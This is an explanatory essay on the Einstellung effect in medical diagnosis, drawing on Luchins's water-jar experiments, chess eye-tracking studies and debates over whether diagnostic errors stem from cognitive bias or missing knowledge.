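# The Einstellung effect in clinical diagnosis: how a first impression shapes later reasoning

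## The Einstellung effect and how a diagnosis begins

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one they could otherwise have found. The German word *Einstellung* means an attitude or a setting, and psychologists writing in English often call it a "mental set". They have demonstrated the effect with arithmetic puzzles, mazes and chess positions. In medicine the familiar solution is a diagnosis. A doctor hears the first few facts about a patient, recognises a pattern and thinks of a disease, often the right one. If it is wrong, having thought of it may make the right diagnosis harder to find. Doctors and psychologists disagree about how often that happens.

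### Luchins's water jars

The standard demonstration dates from 1942, when the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published a monograph on the effect. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a thesis from McGill University, traces the idea to unpublished experiments that Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. In those experiments, people who had got used to solving a type of problem in one way overlooked an obvious and simple solution to a new problem, while people without the habit tended to see it. Luchins adapted this design into a pencil-and-paper test and gave it to thousands of people of all ages.

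Participants imagine three jars without markings and as much water as they like. They have to measure out a stated amount. In one early problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar, which leaves 106, and then fill the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

If the jars are A, B and C in that order, the method is B − A − 2C. The next four problems have different numbers but the same method. People solve them quickly because they only need to put the new numbers into the formula.

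Next the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the target is 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the first jar and pour off 3 units (23 − 3 = 20). This is called a two-solution problem because it has both a familiar solution and a better one. Most people go on using the formula. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems of this kind used the formula.

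Then the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. This one-solution problem is nearly identical to the ones before it, but the familiar formula now gives 42. The solution is 28 − 3. Many of Luchins's participants gave up and said it was impossible, as the psychologists Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod recount in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

*同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese paper on how students' answers to such problems changed over fifteen years, reprints Luchins's original series. After a warm-up with two jars, the problems were as follows.

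| Type of problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | Practised method (B − A − 2C) | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | – |
| Practice | 14, 163, 25 | 99 | 163 − 14 − 25 − 25 = 99 | – |
| Practice | 18, 43, 10 | 5 | 43 − 18 − 10 − 10 = 5 | – |
| Practice | 9, 42, 6 | 21 | 42 − 9 − 6 − 6 = 21 | – |
| Practice | 20, 59, 4 | 31 | 59 − 20 − 4 − 4 = 31 | – |
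| Two-solution | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Two-solution | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| One-solution | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | fails (gives 42) | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Using the long method on a two-solution problem may be sensible. Shulman argued roughly this: someone with the formula ready finishes in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. But this defence does not apply to the one-solution problem, where the formula gives a wrong answer and the person gets stuck. That problem is not hard in itself. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet point out in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) that Luchins's control group, who had done none of the earlier problems, solved it quickly.

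In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalls that a member of his thesis committee at New York University thought such large statistical differences between groups were impossible. Luchins ran the experiment in one of that professor's own classes and asked for a show of hands. Most students had used the roundabout method. The professor was amazed but still insisted that some uncontrolled factor must be at work.

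The amount of practice seems to matter beyond the first problem, contrary to what Luchins believed. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Of the students with no practice, 95% solved the one-solution problem, as did everyone who had done five or ten practice problems. Success fell to 75% after 20 problems and 43% after 40. The preference for the long method appeared much sooner. Among students with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the opening two-solution problems, compared with 22% of those who had done one practice problem.

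Each group had only about thirteen students, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, people seem to favour a familiar method almost at once, and to become unable to see an alternative only after much repetition. That inability is the main concern in medicine, where reaching the right diagnosis slowly usually does less harm than never reaching it. An experienced doctor has had far more than 40 practice problems, though far more varied ones.

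### A test in two parts

Luchins's design can distinguish the Einstellung effect from ignorance. A person shows the effect only if they miss the right answer when a familiar one is present but can find it when the familiar one is absent. Otherwise, something else explains the error.

A doctor may miss a rare disease because the patient's symptoms resemble those of a common one, or because the doctor could not have recognised the rare disease in any patient. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the detail that suggests the common disease and give the case to the same doctor, or to doctors of similar ability. If they now find the rare disease, they had the knowledge to diagnose it and the misleading detail caused the error; otherwise, they lacked that knowledge.

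The jar experiment compared two groups of different people. The control group showed that the last problem was solvable, and the practised group failed to solve it. This is good evidence about the groups, but it cannot show that the formula caused any particular participant to fail, since a few people might have failed anyway. Bilalić and colleagues later tested the same people, who were expert chess players, in both conditions.

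A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice than a wrong answer to a jar problem. A person who ends up with 42 units instead of 25 knows at once that the method has failed, but a doctor seldom gets so clear a signal. Some patients get better whatever the doctor does, and a finding that does not fit the diagnosis may have an innocent explanation, so a doctor can hold a wrong diagnosis for days without feeling stuck.

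### How early doctors think of a disease

Many textbooks and teachers have told medical students to collect the facts first and interpret them afterwards. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving*, gives the example of the physician Lawrence Weed, who wanted a complete set of data on every patient, except in emergencies, before anyone took a further step. Under this approach, the doctor would have most of the findings before forming a first impression, so the impression would have little left to distort.

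In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied physicians who thought aloud while dealing with simulated patients. The physicians named specific diseases early, usually when a finding struck them as odd. According to *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), they formed one or very few hypotheses within the first few seconds, based on minimal information.

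These hypotheses then guide the doctor's search for information. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, explain that a doctor can work out what else should be present if a hypothesis were true, and then look for it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, asks about fever and listens to the lungs. Psychologists call this hypothetico-deductive reasoning. Bowen (2013) describes an expert trainee doctor working in the same way. An early impression, possibly unconscious, leads to a series of questions, and the patient's answers lead to more questions and to a physical examination with a definite aim. Bowen thinks of this process as a search for information that separates one explanation from another.

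Doctors consider only a few hypotheses at a time, partly because memory is limited. Kourtidis and colleagues cite a model in which people can keep only a small number of hypotheses in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Those hypotheses guide the doctor's questions and interpretation of the answers. If a disease is not among them, the doctor may never ask the question that would have pointed to it.

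The early hypotheses are often good. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 visits to primary care doctors. In 78% of them, the doctor produced the correct hypothesis from the patient's main complaint alone, and in another 16% from the history, the patient's own account of the illness. The physical examination and urgent laboratory tests mostly helped to eliminate alternatives. The figures show that the right disease was among the doctor's early ideas, but not whether it was the first or the favourite. Another limitation is that patients in primary care tend to have common complaints.

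Sprafka had already connected early hypotheses with Luchins in the 1973 dissertation. Fifteen physicians worked through four written cases. In one case, those who thought of the correct disease early needed less information to solve it. Another case opened with an attractive but wrong diagnosis. Every physician who solved it thought of the correct disease only late. Those who failed never thought of it, and they restricted the range of information they collected. Sprafka took this as an apparent example of the Einstellung effect. It meets only one part of the two-part test, because Sprafka describes no comparable group who worked on the case without the misleading opening, and the physicians who failed may simply have found it too hard.

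In one observed case, a physician who had decided that a patient was hysterical and had no physical disease asked a set of routine questions, then made no use of the answers that counted against this idea. Elstein and Schwarz make the general point that thoroughness and accuracy are separate, since a doctor can misread a full set of facts or correctly interpret just a few.

Sprafka tested whether instructions about when to form hypotheses affected the diagnostic accuracy of thirty medical students about to enter their fourth year. Some were told to form hypotheses early, some to withhold judgement until the end, and some were told nothing about timing. The instructions made no difference to accuracy. When Sprafka regrouped the students by what they had actually done, it made little difference whether they had formed their first hypothesis early or late, or had considered many or few. With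 only thirty students split into three groups, the study could not have detected a modest effect, but its results don't support the idea that early hypotheses are the main source of error or that doctors would do better by delaying them.

Students and experienced physicians both form hypotheses early in a diagnosis. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the two groups went about diagnosis in the same way, but the experts had better hypotheses. Researchers also found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, which suggests that success depends more on knowing the particular disease than on a general talent for reasoning.

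### Pattern recognition and the differential diagnosis

A doctor can recognise a disease in seconds, much as one recognises a face. Elstein and Schwarz describe two accounts of this pattern recognition and find evidence for both. In the first, the doctor matches the new patient to a particular past patient, which would explain why irrelevant context, such as where on the body a rash appears, can sway a diagnosis. In the second, the doctor matches the patient to a prototype, a general picture of the disease built up over many cases. The doctor does not deliberately weigh alternatives in either account.

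The slower procedure uses a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the patient's findings. For a patient who is short of breath, the list might include heart failure, pneumonia, asthma and a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then looks for findings that favour one disease over another and strikes off those that no longer fit. In daily practice, doctors usually rely on pattern recognition rather than a rigorous list, according to Mandell's *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, a chapter of the Merck medical manual.

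Elstein and Schwarz think that experienced doctors recognise easy cases and test hypotheses systematically in difficult ones. Which cases are easy depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience. A difficult case can look easy, and the doctor then sees no reason to list possible diagnoses, or makes a short list with a clear favourite. Elstein and Schwarz add that in many complex cases the initial hypotheses do not include the correct diagnosis, so the doctor has to rethink the problem as findings come in. They say this is harder for a doctor who has become committed to one hypothesis.

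### One patient and five terms

Writers on diagnostic error use several other terms for what goes wrong after a first impression, and they often apply more than one to the same event. An invented case helps to distinguish them.

A 68-year-old smoker who has had two kidney stones comes to an emergency department with sudden pain in his left side. He says it feels like the last time. He fainted at home, his blood pressure is rather low, and his urine test shows no blood. The doctor diagnoses a third kidney stone. In fact, his aorta, the body's main artery, has swollen inside his abdomen and begun to leak, and he will probably die without surgery.

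Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. The doctor in this case did so by never asking what else could cause such pain in a man of 68. Mandell counts premature closure among the most common errors and warns that it is especially likely when a patient seems to be having another bout of a known disorder.

Elstein and Schwarz use "anchoring" to mean that people start from an initial judgement and adjust it too little. Suppose that the doctor did think of the aorta but began 90% sure of a stone. The faint, the low blood pressure and the clear urine should perhaps have lowered that to 40%, but the doctor came down only to 80%. An anchored doctor may have the right disease in mind the whole time and give it too little weight. Mandell uses the word more loosely, for clinging to a first impression while contrary evidence accumulates.

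Confirmation bias includes both seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. A doctor who suspects a stone seeks such evidence by asking whether the pain spreads to the groin, as it does with a stone, but not feeling the abdomen for a pulsing mass. The doctor favours it by giving great weight to the patient's remark about the last time while attributing the faint to pain.

Fixation error is a term from anaesthesia and emergency care for persisting with a course of action despite growing signs that it is failing. For example, a team might keep giving a man painkillers and waiting for a suspected kidney stone to pass while his blood pressure falls over an hour.

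Someone who calls the case an Einstellung effect is instead claiming that the doctor knows how a leaking aorta presents and would have thought of it if the man had never had a kidney stone. A hospital reviewer might find clear signs of premature closure in the patient's notes and still be unable to tell whether the thought of a stone blocked the right diagnosis or the doctor had never learned that a leaking aorta can cause the same symptoms. The reviewer would also need to know how similar doctors fare with the same patient when he has no history of stones.

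Bilalić and colleagues suspect that a single mechanism causes the Einstellung effect and many of these other biases. They think a first diagnosis directs attention towards the findings that agree with it and away from the rest, so doctors can miss an answer they are capable of finding while sincerely believing that they are looking for alternatives. The rival view is that most diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge and that first impressions are usually sound. It is based on the finding that accuracy depends more on mastery of the subject than on strategy.

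## The view that the first diagnosis captures attention

Luchins's participants had never seen the water-jar problems before, and even forty practice problems do not make someone an expert. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked whether a familiar idea can also block people who have mastered a subject. They chose chess players because strong players have years of experience and a rating, calculated from results against other players, that measures their skill. They could use the ratings to work out how much a familiar idea reduces a player's skill.

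The chess research behind this view started from a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma. Six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better one, and gave the better one in only 11% of their answers. Six other players of matching strength saw similar positions where the familiar solution didn't work, and gave the better one in 69% of their answers. But Saariluoma had asked for checkmate as fast as possible, which left players little time to look past their first idea, and few of them were very strong.

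### One position, two checkmates

Bilalić and colleagues showed each player a chess position and asked for the shortest way for White to win. Players had unlimited time and thought aloud. The position contains two forced checkmates, and the shorter one is less familiar. The longer one ends in a "smothered mate", a pattern that all young players learn. White sacrifices the queen, forcing a black piece to capture it on the king's escape square, and a knight then checkmates the trapped king.

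| White's move | Familiar mate | Short mate |
|---|---|---|
| First | Queen to e6, check | Queen to e6, check |
| Second | Knight to f7, check | Queen to h6 |
| Third | Knight to h6, double check | Queen captures beside the king, mate |
| Fourth | Queen to g8, and a black rook must take it | – |
| Fifth | Knight to f7, mate | – |

Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the one-solution version. It is the same position with one black bishop on a different square, where it can capture the knight that would have given mate on f7. The three-move mate still works. A second group of weaker players saw only this version.

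| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| 6 International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A players | 2 | not shown | 63% |
| 8 Class B players | 1 | not shown | 13% |
| 8 Class C players | 0 | not shown | 0% |

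Every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Most Masters and all the Candidate Masters failed to find one, but found it once the bishop had moved. This meets both parts of the test for an Einstellung effect in the same people.

Other experts did not expect the result. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve of them and asked how many players would find the short one. They guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would. One said that "no Master would miss" it.

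All the Grand Masters found the short checkmate, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise makes people more flexible. This result doesn't show whether clinical experience protects doctors in the same way.

### A cost of three standard deviations

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect in chess players. They took strong players' success rate when both mates were available, then asked how weak a player would have to be to do equally badly when only the short mate was available. Chess ratings have an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points.

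International Masters scored 50% with both mates available, while Class A players, who are three standard deviations weaker, scored 63% with only the short mate. Masters scored 18%, and Class B players, also three standard deviations weaker, scored 13%. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero. So a familiar solution reduced the experts to about the level of players 600 points below them. Bilalić and colleagues noted in 2010 that the chance of losing an ordinary game to someone that much weaker is close to zero.

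These percentages come from very few people. The 13% is one player out of eight, and the 18% is two out of eleven. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is the least informative, because both groups scored zero and could still differ a good deal in ability.

A second experiment supports the estimate better. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 new experts five other pairs of positions, asked for the best move and allowed five minutes for each. One pair was so easy that every expert solved it. On the other four, International and Grand Masters averaged 92% on the two-solution versions, and Class A players averaged 91% on the one-solution versions. In the same comparison, Masters averaged 69% and Class B players 66%, while Candidate Masters averaged 35% and Class C players 47%. Again, every expert who missed the best move found it when the familiar solution was removed.

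In the easy pair, the familiar move did not mislead any of the experts, but more than half of the Class C players missed the better move when the familiar one was available, and all of them found it when the familiar one was not. The strength of the effect therefore depends on how hard the better answer is for the person looking for it. A misleading first impression might be more likely to affect a doctor when the true disease is one they know but rarely see than when it is one they see every week.

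### Where the players looked

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded chess players' eye movements to find out why they missed the short mate. In two new groups of Candidate Masters, everyone given the one-solution problem found the short mate, but no one given the two-solution problem did.

The players in the first group said they had found the smothered mate and then looked for a quicker solution. But throughout that search they kept looking at squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one. The second group at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then concentrated on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the solution.

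When Bilalić and McLeod told the players that the quick mate had also been available in the first position, one said, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different problem (*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, 2014).

Bilalić and colleagues explain these results with a loop. Recognising a familiar pattern activates a schema, which is the person's stored knowledge of how to deal with that kind of situation. The schema directs attention towards the features relevant to it and away from others. The person then picks up mainly information that fits, takes it as confirmation that the schema is the right one, and becomes less likely to consider another. This doesn't feel like bias to the person, who is sincerely examining evidence and keeps finding that it fits.

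For the man with the leaking aorta, the earlier kidney stones would supply the familiar pattern, and his "yes" when asked about groin pain would seem to confirm it. His low blood pressure is on the chart all along, but the doctor glances at it at most, because it is not part of the doctor's picture of a kidney stone.

In the manuscript of the 2010 paper, Bilalić and colleagues add that people either fail to notice things that do not fit, or notice and discard them. A doctor who never registers the low blood pressure needs someone to point it out, but one who has put it down to pain needs a reason to think again. Eye tracking can provide evidence of a failure to notice by showing that a chess player hardly looked at a square, but it cannot show how the player judged a square he did look at.

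Another, simpler explanation for the missed mates is that the players stopped too soon. In the first experiment, those who failed spent a median of only eight or nine seconds looking for a shorter mate. Candidate Masters later took an average of 120 seconds to find that mate in the one-solution problem, and Masters took 44, so the players who failed could not be expected to find it in the time they spent.

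Bilalić and colleagues reply that the players who succeeded searched no longer than those who failed. This is a good argument against the idea that Grand Masters succeeded by trying harder, but it does not show what a Candidate Master would have found with another two minutes. The eye movements do suggest that the search was going badly while it lasted. The players probably looked in the wrong place and also gave up quickly because they already had a winning line. Researchers have recorded radiologists' eye movements to study a similar question.

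Bilalić and colleagues support their idea of a single mechanism with examples from perception and memory. Many people who see a black three of hearts for as long as a second report a red one. People also recall fewer American states after an experimenter names a few. In each case, as in the chess result, something already in mind seems to get in the way of something else. This resemblance does not establish a common cause, and Bilalić and colleagues leave that question to future work in their 2010 paper.

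### A second-best move and a blunder

In these experiments the familiar solution was usually a good one. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested what happens when the familiar solution is bad. They asked 17 expert and 17 novice players to choose White's best move, with up to three minutes for each position. In four of the positions, White seemed to have a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's pieces prevented it and the best move was elsewhere. They also mixed in eight ordinary positions to hide the purpose of the experiment.

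In one of the four positions, the familiar move was good but second best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose a blunder, and most of the novices avoided them too.

Experts first looked at the tempting corner after about 0.4 seconds and novices after 0.7, so the familiar idea attracted both groups almost at once. Players who went on to choose the second-best move kept looking at that corner until they answered, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the corner. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices turned their attention elsewhere.

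Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, a player who thinks a few steps ahead sees it fail and has a reason to look for another. But when the familiar move is the second-best one, the player sees White's position improve. If this is right, people can get past their first idea once they find out that it does not work.

The evidence has some gaps. The familiar move was second-best in only one position, and every player saw that position before the three in which the familiar move was a blunder, so some may have grown warier as they went along. Sheridan and Reingold also did not remove the familiar move and test the same players again, as Bilalić and colleagues had done, so some of the sixteen who chose it may have been unable to find the best move anyway. Six of the sixteen had not ruled out the checkmate, so they had misread the position.

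Sheridan and Reingold also found a weakness in looking time as a measure. Some of the successful experts looked back at the tempting corner in short, frequent glances to plan how their chosen move would affect the pieces there, while players stuck on the familiar move looked for longer at a stretch. Total looking time does not distinguish these patterns, so the original eye-tracking study may have overstated how firmly the familiar mate held the players' attention.

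### Groopman, Croskerry and diagnostic traps

When Bilalić and colleagues extend their account to medicine, they cite *How Doctors Think*, a 2007 book by the American physician Jerome Groopman. Bilalić and McLeod quote Groopman's conclusion that in most of the misdiagnoses he reviewed, the doctors knew the clinical facts but "missed diagnoses because they fell into cognitive traps."

One of the book's cases concerns a patient named Anne Dodge. According to Washington Monthly's *shot in the dark* (2007), a review of the book, a first physician labelled her as anorexic, and each later doctor interpreted her symptoms in that light until a doctor named Falchuk looked further. Bilalić and McLeod think the familiar idea often comes from a colleague's diagnosis, as it did here, because accepting an existing diagnosis takes less effort than rethinking the case.

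Much of Groopman's vocabulary comes from Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Nova Scotia who began his career as an experimental psychologist. As head of an emergency department in the 1990s, Croskerry listed the errors he saw and sorted them into types. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments stem from errors of thinking, and that doctors can prevent many of them by monitoring their own reasoning.

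*What's the Trouble?* (Groopman, 2007), a New Yorker article, describes several of these traps. Its example closest to the chess experiments involves Harrison Alter, an emergency physician in Tuba City, Arizona. In three weeks, dozens of people had come to his hospital with viral pneumonia. Then a woman in her sixties arrived with a slight fever, breathing almost twice as fast as normal. Her lungs sounded clear, her chest X-ray did not show the white streaks of viral pneumonia, and her white blood cell count was normal. Her blood was slightly acidic. Alter diagnosed pneumonia at a stage too early to show on an X-ray.

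A few minutes later another doctor told Alter that the woman had aspirin poisoning. Alter saw immediately that this was right. His teachers had drilled the condition into him, and she was a classic case. She had even told him that she had taken "a few aspirin", but he had not asked how many, and the number was several dozen.

This case comes close to passing the two-part test. Alter clearly knew the disease, and a colleague recognised it in the same patient, but there is no evidence that Alter would have found it without the run of pneumonia cases. Recognising an answer when someone else supplies it is easier than thinking of it. The case also illustrates the interpretation half of the loop, because Alter saw the clear X-ray and the normal cell count but explained them away. An eye tracker would therefore have recorded nothing unusual.

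Groopman's other cases fit this view less well. Croskerry once examined a forest ranger in his early forties who had chest pain. The man was lean and fit, had never smoked and had no family history of heart disease. His electrocardiogram, chest X-ray and blood tests were normal. Croskerry told him that the chance of a heart problem was "about zero" and sent him home. The next morning the ranger came back with a heart attack. Croskerry says the man's healthy appearance influenced him too much.

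Croskerry considered a heart problem and tested for it, and the tests produced no contrary finding for him to overlook. His mistake was to treat normal results as decisive when, as he says, about half of such cases do not show on an electrocardiogram. A colleague said that he himself would have ordered fewer tests. The ranger's appearance may have made Croskerry too confident, but it did not keep him from thinking of the right disease.

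Groopman and Hartzband (2008), in *Mindful Medicine*, describe an error Groopman made as a trainee. An elderly woman complained of discomfort under her breastbone. Her examination and tests were normal, so he diagnosed acid reflux and prescribed antacids, which helped only a little. She complained for weeks, but he told her each time to keep taking the antacids. She then arrived in the emergency room in shock, with a tear in the wall of her aorta.

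Groopman and Hartzband give three causes for the error. Groopman anchored on reflux, in the loose sense that he clung to it, reflux came easily to mind because he had seen so much of it, and he had come to regard the patient as a complainer. He discounted the weeks of failed treatment, although that kind of feedback might have led a chess player to reexamine the board. It is less clear whether he could have made the right diagnosis, since his teachers told him at the time that it could be difficult.

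In another case, Groopman cut short his examination of a cancer patient with a fever because he liked the man and wanted to spare him discomfort, and so he missed an abscess. Croskerry calls this an affective error. It did not involve a first diagnosis blocking a better one, so diagnostic traps include more than the Einstellung effect, and each needs its own evidence.

Groopman's stories were also chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often a doctor with the same first impression was right or noticed the error in time. They make it plausible that a capable doctor can miss a disease he knows well, but the experimental evidence for the mechanism still comes from chess.

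### From the chessboard to the patient

A player who settles for smothered mate still wins, but takes two moves more than necessary, whereas a doctor who settles for a wrong diagnosis may give the wrong treatment. The two-solution problem therefore resembles a less common medical situation, in which the first diagnosis is correct but incomplete, as when a radiologist finds one real abnormality on a scan and misses a second. Sheridan and Reingold make this comparison, though they note that the cause of the radiologists' error is disputed.

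A wrong diagnosis is more like the one-solution problem, where the familiar idea still comes to mind but no longer works. Every expert found the short mate in that problem, but they took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 for experts of similar skill who had not seen the first problem. Bilalić and colleagues think that the smothered mate kept distracting the slower group even after it had become impossible. On this evidence, a misleading first idea should delay an expert's correct diagnosis more often than it prevents it.

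That is reassuring only if the doctor learns that the first idea has failed, and doctors seldom get as clear a signal as a chess player who sees that the bishop can take the knight. Alter could reconcile a clear X-ray with pneumonia by supposing that the disease was at an early stage, and early pneumonia sometimes doesn't show on an X-ray.

Even in chess, players do not always notice that a familiar move is wrong. In one position from the second experiment, the familiar move loses the game by force. Experts did worse on this position than on the others, and only 13% of the Candidate Masters found the best move. The position may just have been harder, since none of the players saw the best move immediately. Still, the result seems to conflict with Sheridan and Reingold's finding that experts reject blunders. The most likely explanation is that players drop a bad move when they can see what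 is wrong with it. If so, the most dangerous first diagnosis is one that the available findings make doubtful but do not rule out.

The chess experiments may understate the danger in medicine in two other ways. Bilalić and colleagues told their players to find the shortest win, and the setting probably made them suspicious, but nobody tells a doctor that there is a better explanation for a patient's illness. The players could also see the whole board, while a doctor who does not ask the right question may never get the finding that would correct the first diagnosis.

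A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues points to a related risk, ruling an idea out too firmly. Twelve chess players who specialized in one line of play first saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a single misplaced piece spoils it. All of them solved both. In a third position, that piece was still misplaced, but other changes had made the plan good again. Only four players found it, all of them Grand Masters. Most of the others mentioned the plan but rejected it. A doctor who has rightly excluded a disease could make the same mistake later, when the patient's condition has changed and the original reason for excluding it no longer holds.

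## The view that errors come from missing knowledge

The chess players in these experiments knew the better move, because they found it once the familiar one was no longer available. Geoff Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University in Canada, doubts that doctors who get a diagnosis wrong usually know the right one in this way. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that diagnostic errors arise because the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge, not because of how the doctor processes information. On this account, a doctor who mistakes a leaking aorta for a kidney stone typically knows too little about how a leaking aorta presents.

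Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, compare a doctor's thought processes to engines and knowledge to fuel, and say that errors come from the fuel. They include textbook knowledge but give most weight to what a doctor learns from years of seeing patients, so a doctor could pass every examination and still not have enough of it.

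Doctors who hold this view accept that their colleagues use mental shortcuts, and that a shortcut often comes just before an error. McLaughlin, Eva and Norman (2014) think that people blame the shortcut too readily, because the root cause is a gap in the doctor's knowledge. Suppose two doctors both name the first disease that a rash brings to mind. One has seen hundreds of rashes and is right, while the other has seen a dozen and is wrong. Both took the same shortcut, so the shortcut can't explain why only one of them made a mistake.

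### Fast and slow thinking

Writers on both sides use the vocabulary of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and includes pattern recognition. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and a doctor uses it to work through a differential diagnosis. According to Pelaccia and colleagues, many emergency physicians believe that System 1 produces biased first ideas and that System 2 has to catch them, so they advise trainees to watch their own thinking for bias. Pelaccia and colleagues instead believe that both systems draw on the same knowledge and fail when it is inadequate.

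Slow reasoning can fail. The doctor who asks the man with left-sided pain only the questions that suit a kidney stone is asking them deliberately. The doctor could ask twice as many, just as carefully, and still not recognize that the problem is in the aorta without knowing which question would reveal it.

The main support for the knowledge view is that diagnosis improves with experience. Norman, Young and Brooks call non-analytic reasoning, their term for pattern recognition, a central part of diagnostic expertise at all levels. Pelaccia and colleagues add that as doctors see more cases, their fast hypotheses get better and slow reasoning mostly confirms them. The ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning*, from Canada's Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons, reports that experienced clinicians are more accurate than junior ones. If fast thinking were the main source of error, doctors should instead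 make more mistakes as they gain experience. Pelaccia and colleagues say that an older physician reasons no better than a young medical student, so the difference in accuracy must come from remembered cases.

The evidence on experience doesn't fit this argument neatly. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, cite studies in which doctors with more experience in practice tended to be slightly less accurate. Perhaps doctors learn fast during training and then let some of their knowledge go out of date, or see the same few diseases for decades. Either explanation would be consistent with the view that errors come from missing knowledge, but it would also mean that years in practice are a poor measure of what a doctor knows.

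Norman's side also objects to the origins of the idea of bias, which Pelaccia and colleagues trace to 1970s research that assumed human judgement is especially prone to error. In the best-known problem from that research, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Anyone who reads English can understand the problem, so a wrong answer can't come from missing expertise. Missing expertise can cause a wrong diagnosis, however, so doctors' mistakes may have a different cause from mistakes on such puzzles.

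### Do slower diagnoses turn out better?

If doctors make mistakes because they think fast, slower diagnoses should be more accurate. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just sat the second part of a national qualifying examination. Each graduate diagnosed 25 written cases of varying difficulty. Quicker answers were more often right, with a correlation between time and accuracy of −0.54, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

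The same pattern appeared within 23 of the 25 cases. Everyone faced the same difficulty within a case, so the pattern doesn't arise only because people answer easy cases both quickly and correctly. It also remained after Sherbino and colleagues allowed for the graduates' examination scores. In 19 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. The most likely explanation is that those who knew the disease recognised it at once, and the others were slow because they were searching for knowledge they didn't have.

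This doesn't show what would happen if the same doctor slowed down. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, using second-year residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told some to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate.

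If slow thinking protects doctors from errors, interruptions should also reduce accuracy, because they take up the working memory that slow thinking needs. ICE Blog describes an experiment in which researchers used medical trivia and loudspeaker announcements to interrupt doctors as they worked on a case, and the doctors' accuracy did not change.

Doctors can judge some images in less than a second. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues studied how long doctors need to look. Residents and senior doctors saw electrocardiograms and chest X-rays for between 0.175 and 1 second and had to say whether each was normal. They were right about 70 to 83% of the time, and longer exposures helped only slightly. In a second experiment, doctors had between 1 and 20 seconds to make a diagnosis. Those who looked for longer caught slightly more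 real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy was nearly constant from 5 to 20 seconds. Pelaccia and colleagues summarise recent results of this kind.

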